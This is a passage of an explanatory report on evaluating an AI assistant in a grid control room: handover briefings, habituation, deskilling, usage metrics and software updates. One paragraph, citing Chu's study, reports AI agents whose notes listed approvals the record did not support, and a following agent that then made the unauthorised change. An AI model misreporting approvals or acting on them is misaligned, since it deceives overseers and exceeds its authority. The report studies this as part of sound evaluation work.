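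Several experiments have measured how information changes along chains of AI-written text. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through 100 steps, telling the model each time to share the important parts. Only 34% of the 26 facts and details they tracked survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Hedged statements were among the first to disappear, half of them after a single step. Human readers nevertheless found text from such chains more credible than the originals. The model also toned down texts that began with extreme claims, so it did not make everything sound more certain. For a control room, the loss of doubt is the greater concern, since an unconfirmed diagnosis should stay marked as unconfirmed until somebody checks it.

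In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models repeatedly translate texts out of English and back. After 100 rounds through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for dropping a load of slabs had become one about a small car that received compensation. Translation through French distorted the texts much less, and tighter instructions also reduced the distortion. The models were small and are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that errors accumulate than of how quickly they would accumulate with current models.

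The most useful experiment for designing a briefing is a newer one, reported in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu (2026) had AI agents play small games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned only as much as the single agent had after two and a half to four rounds.

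Liu then let the writers see the full record of all earlier rounds, but kept the notes equally short. In the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, and 40% for a weaker one. Asking one of the strongest models to mark what it had verified, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference. Giving the assistant the original record therefore helps more than improving the template.

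Liu's results also fit the calculation based on how often facts are lost and rediscovered. In one strong model's notes, a correct fact stayed correct in the next note 89% of the time, so it was lost 11% of the time, and a missing fact appeared 14% of the time. At those rates, the share of facts recorded correctly should settle at 14 ÷ (14 + 11), or 56%. In the experiment it levelled off at 50%. Wrong statements were rare, at 6% of the facts in late notes, but the next note repeated them 60% of the time and corrected them only 16% of the time.

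An assistant's long-term memory can deteriorate in a similar way. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model rewrote its stored lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

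Summaries can also include approvals that the record does not support. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied notes that AI agents wrote so that they could continue a task after most of its history had been deleted. With two small models, 0.1% and 1.3% of the notes included an unsupported approval. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the note still listed the change as approved. The next agent made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced such statements with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but only from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

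At a rate of 1.3%, about nine of the invented room's 730 briefings a year would contain a false approval. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because Chu's tasks were artificial and larger models may do better. These experiments also lacked the people and displays that a control room has between one briefing and the next. The evaluator has to test how many errors they would stop, because this is unknown. In the meantime, the assistant should write every briefing from the original records and link each statement to the entry that supports it. A link to an earlier briefing should not count as evidence.

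### Changes that the next crew cannot see

The assistant itself causes some breaks in continuity. Suppose the night crew in the invented room accepts the assistant's recommendation to open a line because a storm is approaching. The day crew finds the line open after the storm has passed. If the briefing mentions the action but not the reason, the crew may leave the line open too long or close it too early. The evaluator can ask the incoming crew why the line is open and what would justify closing it.

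A change in settings can be even harder to notice. A night crew tired of false calls for help might set the assistant to call only when its confidence falls below 70%, instead of 90%. The day crew would then get fewer calls and may conclude that the grid is calmer. At Buncefield, any member of the control-room staff could change the alarm settings, although the investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

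The assistant's software version and memory can change between shifts too, so the briefing should list every change to the version, the settings and the instructions stored in memory, with the time and the person responsible. After each change, the evaluator can rerun the same ten recorded cases and tell the crews if the advice differs. Updates should not coincide with a handover, when neither crew has time to notice a difference.

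### Tracing open problems

The evaluator measures continuity in live operation by following individual problems from the first sign until somebody closes them. For every shift, the evaluator notes what the briefing contained, what the crew believed, who was responsible for the next step, and whether anyone had checked the diagnosis.

An evaluator who starts from the current briefing will find only the problems that earlier shifts kept passing on. The sample should come from other sources, such as maintenance orders, recorded phone calls and the unfiltered alarm stream. At Buncefield, an evaluator who relied on the defect log would have found none of the 14 gauge failures.

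| Count | Definition | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | The problem is still open, but the incoming crew cannot name it | Another department may have taken it over |
| Reopened | A crew treats as new a problem that an earlier crew had logged or closed | It may be a new fault with the same symptoms |
| Without an owner | At the handover, nobody is responsible for the next step | The log may name someone who is on leave |

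Suppose the evaluator in the invented room follows 40 problems through a total of 400 handovers, and crews drop a problem 20 times. The loss rate is 20/400, or 5% per handover, the same rate assumed at the start. The evaluator should also measure this rate before the assistant is installed.

The three counts belong together because an assistant can prevent nearly all drops by carrying every item forward. If the list grows from 15 items to 60, crews may stop reading it, and problems that nobody is working on will look as if someone is handling them. A fall in dropped items is an improvement only if the number of items without an owner does not rise.

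### Testing a chain of crews

A simulated sequence of shifts can show how long a dangerous false belief would survive, which live tracing can't. *Passing the Baton* describes a simple model for such a test, which Parke, Hobbs and Kanki developed at NASA. Five people in turn continued the same unfinished repair of eight bolts. Each worked for ten minutes and then had five minutes to brief the next. With written notes alone, an average of 6.2 bolts ended up wrong, compared with 3.5 when people also talked face to face. Adding an audio or video recording to the notes helped almost as much as talking.

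People who had only notes wrote the most, yet they did no better than people who could leave no message. The participants were members of the public, and the task was much simpler than running a grid. But the design measures the state of the work at the end of the chain, which scores for single briefings leave out. Parke and colleagues mention that real aircraft maintenance problems can last 12 to 15 shifts.

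In the invented room, the evaluator could start a simulated week with a false assumption, such as the supposed sensor fault on transformer 3. The six crews each work for 30 minutes, with five handovers between them. As in other trials with seeded errors, the crews must be able to discover the truth, here by comparing the reading with a second sensor. Each scenario also needs a true warning that sounds unlikely.

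With six such chains, each built around a different assumption and starting with a different crew, the evaluator might get these results:

| Who writes the briefing | Handover at which someone challenges the assumption | Challenges per handover |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 1st, 2nd and 4th | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Assistant | 3rd, never, never | 1 of 13 (8%) |

The last column shows the number of challenges divided by the number of handovers up to and including the challenge. A chain without a challenge contributes all five of its handovers. Recording it as a challenge at the fifth handover would make the assistant look better than it was. Even with this method, a gap this large in the crews' favour would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the evaluator should also examine how each false belief survived.

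The simulation should continue for at least two handovers after a challenge, with extra sessions if necessary. If the assistant still draws on old briefings, it may bring back an error that a crew has already corrected.

### The same advice, different crews

Buncefield had eight supervisors, which is a reason to compare crews within the same week, before their habits and skills have had months to change. In the invented control room, each crew receives about 93 recommendations a week. Even if every crew were equally likely to follow each one, with a probability of 90%, the highest and lowest shares followed would differ by about eight percentage points on average. A larger gap may still reflect the weather or the time of day, because one crew may have worked two stormy nights while another had quiet afternoons.

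The evaluator can compare crews more fairly by giving them all the same recorded cases, away from the live desk and with the same software version. The cases should include both correct and incorrect advice, so that the evaluator can distinguish a crew that is just more cautious from one that has a way of checking advice that other crews could learn.

In live operation, the evaluator can also count how often one crew follows a recommendation and the next reverses it even though grid conditions have not changed. Some reversals correct a mistake. When there is no reason in the log, the evaluator should ask both crews what they thought the recommendation was for. If their answers differ, the reason for the action was lost in the handover. If they agree on the purpose but disagree about the risk, the crews need a common rule for when to follow such advice.

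## Following reliance, skill and routines over months

A crew that uses the assistant well in its first month may use it badly a year later. By then the crew has grown used to good advice, the vendor has changed the software, and operators have stopped practising some of the work the assistant does for them. Evaluators therefore need to keep measuring for at least a year after the assistant enters service, and to separate its effects from those of other changes in the control room.

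### Why the first month misleads

In the first weeks with new software, operators know that managers are watching, and the vendor's staff may be standing behind them. Operators are also slow, because they are still learning where to find the evidence for a recommendation. After several hundred recommendations, they check less, because their checks have found very few errors. Psychologists call this decline *habituation*, and a single serious error can quickly reverse it.

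In the invented control room, the monthly figures might look like this:

| Month | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Median time before accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 110 s |
| 3 | 93% | 20% | 70 s |
| 6 | 98% | 40% | 25 s |
| 7, after a bad switching order | 75% | 5% | 120 s |
| 9 | 93% | 20% | 60 s |

Crews catch nine errors in ten in the first month but only six in ten by the sixth, so managers who looked only at the first month would miss the decline. After the bad switching order, crews reject a quarter of the good advice, and two months later they have lost much of that caution. Their sensitivity is 2.3 in every row, which means their ability to recognise an error doesn't change. Their willingness to agree rises over the first six months, then falls sharply for a while after the bad order.

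Learning and habituation both make operators faster, so speed alone can't distinguish them. Operators who accept advice sooner but still reject as much wrong advice as before have learned to check efficiently. If they follow more wrong advice as they get faster, which happened here, they have probably stopped checking.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they steered by hand with computed guidance, and 7% when they steered from the basic instruments. This suggests that people use the freedom that reliable software gives them to think about something else, but a comparison within a single day can't show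 how fast attention fades.

First-month results also come mostly from crews who have not yet seen the assistant fail badly. Suppose one wrong recommendation in 100 is serious enough to alarm a crew. A crew in the invented room gets about 20 wrong recommendations in a month, so its chance of seeing no serious ones is 0.99^20, or 82%. Over a year, with about 243 wrong recommendations, that chance falls to 9%. The evaluator should record when each crew first saw a serious error and when it first heard about one from colleagues, then plot reliance over the time since each of those dates, as well as since installation.

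### Before and after, or crew by crew

The simplest long-term design is a series of weekly or monthly figures from before and after the assistant is installed. A series is much better than one average before and one after, because it reveals any trend that began before the installation. It can't separate the assistant's effect from that of anything else that started at the same time, such as winter or a new power line.

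A comparison group helps separate a tool's effect from other changes over time. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, studied software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. They gave it to randomly selected US veterans' hospitals and assigned each of the others a random date to stand in for the software's arrival. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, rose by 4.2 percentage points at the 42 hospitals with the software, while it fell by 0.7 points at the 97 without it. A before-and-after comparison using only the hospitals with the software would have missed this decline and slightly understated the benefit.

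A single control room can introduce the assistant to one group of crews at a time and compare the groups. Suppose two crews start in January, two in April and two in July. In May, the first two are in their fifth month of use, the next two are in their second, and the last two still work without the assistant. A stormy May would affect all six crews, whereas habituation should appear first in those that started in January. The plan is also easier to defend to the operators because every crew eventually gets the assistant.

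Crews that start three or six months after the first ones will already have heard stories about the assistant. The evaluator should ask them before they start what they expect of it. Otherwise, a difference in their first month that comes from those stories could be mistaken for an effect of the season.

### When crews with and without the assistant share a grid

Each control-room shift affects the next, whereas one patient's examination in a hospital trial hardly affects another's. When a crew without the assistant takes over from a crew that used it, they may inherit lines that the assistant recommended opening, a briefing that it drafted, and a colleague's remark that "the assistant expects trouble in the north at nine". The unassisted crew then gets some of the assistant's benefits and errors, so the measured difference between the groups shrinks or becomes meaningless.

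How often unassisted crews take over from assisted ones depends on the rota. Suppose crews A and B alternate day and night shifts for two days, then C and D do the same, then E and F. If A, C and E get the assistant first, the other three crews take over from an assisted crew every time. If A and B get it first, only one in eight unassisted shifts follows an assisted one, rising to one in four when C and D get it too. To limit these handovers, the evaluator should introduce the assistant at the same time to crews that hand over to each other.

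Pairing crews weakens the statistics. Three pairs can start in only six possible orders, so even the most favourable pattern could come up by chance one time in six. If the six crews started separately, there would be 720 possible orders, but more of the handovers would be mixed. With so few crews, the evaluator can't have both clean groups and strong statistics, and should say so in the plan.

The remaining mixed shifts need a label in the data. If crew C does worse on shifts after an assisted crew than on its other shifts, the assisted crews may be handing over a grid that is harder to run by hand, which would be worth reporting in its own right. The briefing should also identify every plan that came from the assistant. When operators swap shifts, the log should show who worked with the assistant.

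It also helps to choose outcomes that depend mostly on one crew, such as how crew C diagnoses a fault in the simulator. The number of overloaded lines at night also depends on what the day crew did. Switching the assistant on and off for the whole room in alternate weeks would avoid most mixed handovers, and works well for measuring immediate effects such as response time. It is a poor design for studying skill loss, because operators carry their habits from one week into the next.

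### A schedule for the first year

| When | What the evaluator does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Takes the share of advice followed, the time before accepting and the share of evidence opened from the logs | Early signs of habituation |
| Every month | Has experts judge a random sample of 400 recommendations | Wrong advice followed, right advice rejected |
| Every month | Interviews one operator from each crew for 15 minutes | Reasons, workarounds, checks that have lapsed |
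| Every three months | Observes several shifts, with their handovers | Changes in who does what |
| Every six months | Runs simulator sessions without the assistant, and others with seeded errors | Skill, and reliance under controlled conditions |
| At every update | Reruns a fixed set of old cases | Changes in the assistant itself |

The expert judgements are expensive, and monthly figures based on them are imprecise. Each monthly sample has only about 20 wrong recommendations, so a measured rate of 40% would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points, which could hide most of the changes in the invented series. Pooling three months would reduce the margin to about 12 points, but differences between crews would widen both margins. The evaluator can plot the monthly values but should base decisions on quarterly ones.

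Interviews work best when they start from a specific event. If the evaluator says, "Tell me about the last recommendation you rejected, and who asked you about it," they can compare the operator's answer with the log. Operators are likely to answer yes to a general question such as "Do you still check the advice?"

Each crew needs a baseline result from before installation for comparison with its later simulator sessions without the assistant. Because these sessions also give crews practice, holding them monthly would probably preserve skills that crews would lose in normal service, and the evaluator would report no loss. Two sessions a year is a reasonable compromise, with new scenarios of similar difficulty each time.

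### Swissgrid and the highest possible usage

The most tempting figure to track each month is usage, the share of recommendations that crews follow, because the logs already record it. Swissgrid, Switzerland's grid operator, made usage a goal. It says its Optimizer grew out of several master's theses into a tool that advised operators on control energy, the reserve power that corrects a mismatch between generation and consumption. Operators with decades of experience were sceptical of the first prototype and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time.

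Swissgrid then brought interns into the control room to help, and they raised the usage rate. After a joint meeting, the teams agreed to aim for the highest possible rate. Between January and May 2025, they turned the tool into an autopilot. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the software now activates control energy fully automatically while the operator keeps an overview. In its review of 2025, Swissgrid says the autopilot saved tens of millions of francs.

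The push for usage made some sense, because nobody can learn much about a tool that operators don't use, and the interns removed a practical obstacle. The savings suggest that the recommendations were often good. But neither usage nor savings shows whether operators could recognise the bad ones, and the interns' usage is weak evidence of what the operators thought.

Two crews in the invented room show the problem:

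| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 95% | 40% | 92% |
| Crew B | 97% | 4% | 92% |

Both crews have the same usage rate, but crew A follows ten times as much wrong advice. A crew that followed every correct recommendation and no wrong ones would have a usage rate of 95%, so any higher rate means following wrong recommendations.

A usage target can also hide the software's weaknesses, because rejections are often the first sign of them and operators who know that managers want high usage have a reason to stop rejecting its suggestions. Once the software acts by itself, usage is 100% by definition. Swissgrid's operators still regularly check and categorise the autopilot's results. An evaluator would want to know how many bad activations they find, how soon they find them, and whether they could still choose the reserves themselves if the autopilot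 failed.

### Each update is a new system

Swissgrid says that it continues to enhance the Optimizer, as most owners of such software will. Each update should start a new series of measurements, because the crews' trust comes from experience with the previous version. The evaluator should treat the updated system as new until tests show how much of the old evidence still applies.

The main tool is a fixed set of old cases for which experts have settled the right answers. Suppose the invented room keeps 200, and the old version gets ten of them wrong. The new version gets eight wrong, so the vendor reports an improvement:

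| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 185 | 5 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 3 |

The update corrects seven errors and introduces five. That difference could easily be chance, so the set doesn't show that the new version is better. It does identify five situations in which crews have learned to trust the assistant and no longer should. Those five cases can go into the next simulator session as errors for crews to catch.

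The test set should include rare and dangerous situations as well as ordinary days. The vendor should never see it, because the developers may tune the software to it. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the evaluator should run each case several times. Old cases become less representative as the grid changes, so the evaluator should add recent cases in a separate set and keep comparing versions on the original one.

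If an update changes no important answers, the evaluator tells the crews, marks the date in the monthly series and carries on. If it introduces new errors in serious cases, it needs a simulator trial before release. If it gives the assistant a new task, or lets it act where it used to advise, the managers have to apply their original decision rule again.

Frequent updates make long-term results hard to interpret. If the vendor releases a new version every two months and crews take six months to get used to the assistant, evaluators can't observe that whole process with one version. The contract should therefore let the control room postpone updates that don't fix urgent faults, and return to the previous version if the new one fails.

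### What airline pilots keep and lose

Casner and colleagues also tested how well pilots fly when the automation is off. Their 16 volunteers averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers separated hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and steering, from cognitive ones, such as keeping track of the route.

The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well. During arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds on autopilot, 23% when steering with computed guidance and 15% when steering from basic instruments, but these differences were not statistically significant. They missed few courses or altitudes. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off.

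The cognitive tasks went much worse:

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Set up the radio beacon for navigation | 15 |
| Set the correct course for the final approach | 12 |
| Correctly located the point for abandoning the landing | 9 |
| Completed the whole navigation sequence without an error | 1 |
| Diagnosed a slow altimeter | 13 |
| Diagnosed a faulty heading display | 9 |

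The pilots had more trouble responding to a fault than noticing it. All 16 remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

The experiment does not measure how much skill these pilots had lost, because it has no earlier scores for them and no comparison group. It was also harder than a real flight, because the researchers had disabled the system that reports instrument failures and told the co-pilot not to point out problems. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, but with 16 people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while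 the software navigates keep their skills, but naturally attentive people might simply be better at both following along and navigating themselves.

The results are a good guide to what to test in a control room. After a year with an assistant, operators will probably still know how to send a switching command, but the evaluator should check whether they can still keep track of a changing grid, compare conflicting readings and work out the next step. The tests should use unfamiliar faults, because pilots who had practised with puzzling readings in airline training did no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues think such training may cover only a few well-known failures.

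### The endoscopists and their critics

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. After that, the date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and in the three months after.

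| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, a trial that compared only the last two rows would show a benefit of almost three points from the software, even though doctors had found more before they started using it.

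The design leaves several other explanations open. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand had the largest fall, from 39.7% to 27.6%, which is consistent with a return to normal after an unusually good period.

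Detection also fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, though the smaller fall could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused. If so, their attention had suffered more than their ability, and it might recover quickly. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

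A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline across 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre with the software in half its rooms. Doctors who detected many adenomas before the software arrived did even better without it afterwards, and those who detected few stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. This study wasn't randomised either, and in *Reply to Henry and East* the researchers acknowledge that the same doctors worked with and without AI throughout, which makes the software's direct effect hard to separate from skills they may have gained by using it. Dominitz and colleagues, who had far more data, still describe the risk of skill loss as undetermined.

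So the Polish result is a serious but still unconfirmed warning. Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating in their reply to published letters. In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand a task to reliable software may put their effort into other tasks, and that this is harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. Both ideas suit control rooms, where operators may have to take over at any hour.

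### Few long studies in control rooms

There is very little evidence from control rooms themselves. No published study appears to have followed crews with an AI assistant for a year and measured both their reliance on it and their unaided skill. Reports on the long-running cases at Port Arthur and ENEOS mainly describe what the software did. At TenneT, where GridOptions is in service, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos observed operators in two sessions to work out how future tools should collaborate with them (*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, 2026). A master's thesis from Aalborg University, *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), draws on interviews with two practitioners and one security researcher and identifies skill loss as a risk that energy companies have to manage.

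A control room that followed the schedule above would therefore add something new even with only six crews, and should publish what it finds.

### Routines on paper and at the desk

Individual skill helps keep a grid safe, but much of that safety depends on routines that several people share. Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), distinguish people's general idea of a routine, which they use to explain and justify what they do, from each performance of it by particular people on a particular day. Performances can confirm the idea or gradually change it. The written procedure is separate from both, and people may follow, adapt or ignore it.

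Air traffic control offers the best examples, because researchers spent decades asking what would happen if controllers lost their paper flight strips. Each strip shows one aircraft's flight plan, and controllers write on the strips, reorder them and pass them on. Mackay, in *Is Paper Safer?*, followed a team of controllers near Paris for four months, including nights and weekends, then visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands.

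Mackay's hosts often described practices that differed from what the controllers did. In Maastricht, the host said that controllers had moved from paper to electronic strips. Over two days, the only person who used the electronic strips was a student taking a qualification test. The others ignored them because the strips rearranged themselves, and every controller made notes on a pad of paper. At the Amsterdam approach centre, the host said that controllers no longer wrote on strips, but they had written on 80% of the about 50 used strips the host gave Mackay.

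An evaluator who relied on interviews with managers would have misjudged both rooms. The example of the student in Maastricht suggests that a usage test with an examiner present would have been no better.

Mackay also describes how controllers continually check every aircraft, first on the radar and then on the strips, whether they have one aircraft or two dozen. Its importance would not be clear from any procedure, but this habit keeps them alert when traffic is light and stops them forgetting other aircraft while they solve a conflict. Several controllers distrusted tools that would remove the check at busy times, because they feared they would then stop paying attention at quiet times.

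A short experiment can easily miss such an effect. In *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996) had 20 controllers in Atlanta handle simulated traffic for 25 minutes with strips and 25 minutes without.

| | With strips | Without strips |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching the radar | 14.2 min | 19.0 min |
| Flight plans called up on the computer | 5.8 | 22.4 |
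| Time to grant a pilot's request | 24 s | 35 s |

Neither expert ratings of performance nor the controllers' own workload ratings differed reliably between conditions. The researchers concluded that the benefits of removing the strips seemed to outweigh the harm, but they left open the long-term effects, which worried the controllers near Paris. People who have scanned strips for years won't lose the habit in 25 minutes, and the experiment did not include new controllers who had never acquired it.

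Digital strips have since replaced paper in many European centres. In *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020) examined whether the predicted upheaval had happened, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. Controllers documented their decisions faster, but the radio load remained heavy. They still picked up unspoken information from the radio and combined it with cues from several displays, sometimes going beyond the standard procedure. Such a study has to rely on older descriptions of other control rooms when it has no observations from before the change.

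### Watching a routine change

The invented room can avoid that gap by counting a few routines before installation and repeating the count every three months. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues show how to do this on live traffic in *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?* Their observers were subject-matter experts, who recorded about 220 hours of strip marking at five US centres. Experts can see why a controller made a mark, which camera footage wouldn't show.

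| Question | What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do operators consult? | Calls and questions to colleagues before a switching order | They ask the assistant and nobody else |
| Which checks lapse? | Checks made, divided by occasions for them | The check survives only when someone is watching |
| Who answers for a rejected recommendation? | Requests to explain a rejection, and requests to explain an acceptance | Only rejections need a defence |
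| Where does the saved time go? | Outage requests, extra duties, training hours and staff per shift | Staff numbers fall before anyone has tested the smaller crew |

The procedure does not require the early phone call to the neighbouring control room, so an audit would find no problem if operators made it less often. For example, they might make the call before 54 of 60 line openings in the month before installation, but before only 33 of 60 in a month half a year later. If one early call in 50 reveals a repair that is missing from the data, the 21 calls no longer made each month would have revealed about one such repair every two and a half months. The managers could make the early call compulsory or have the neighbour's repairs added to the data.

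Who answers for a decision can change how much operators rely on an assistant, even if their trust in it stays the same. Mackay notes that controllers have the final say over their tools because, after an accident, "computers do not go to jail, controllers do". Strips also make responsibility visible, since everyone can see who picks one up. An operator who follows an assistant's wrong recommendation can blame the assistant, but has to justify rejecting a correct one alone. If the software also requires a typed reason to reject a recommendation but only one click to accept it, accepting is the easier choice for a tired operator. Requiring an equally short reason for both would reduce that pressure. Managers can reduce it further by reviewing some accepted recommendations as closely as rejected ones.

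The time an assistant saves rarely stays free. Managers may accept more repair requests, give operators reports to write, or leave a post empty when somebody retires. Operators can anticipate this and may bargain over it. When French controllers got a keyboard for changing flight plans in 1965, they demanded and received a bonus for using it. Operators who expect the assistant to eliminate a colleague's job have a reason not to use it, and their low usage would then be weak evidence of the quality of its advice.

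Suppose the invented assistant saves each crew a net 90 minutes per shift. Three operators work a combined 36 hours per shift, so the saving is about 4%. Removing one operator would take away 12 hours, eight times as much as the assistant saves. The crew would miss that person most during a disturbance, when the assistant saves the least time and may fail. A crew of two with an assistant is a different system from the crew of three that passed the trials, so the managers should hold it to the same limits before they change the rota.
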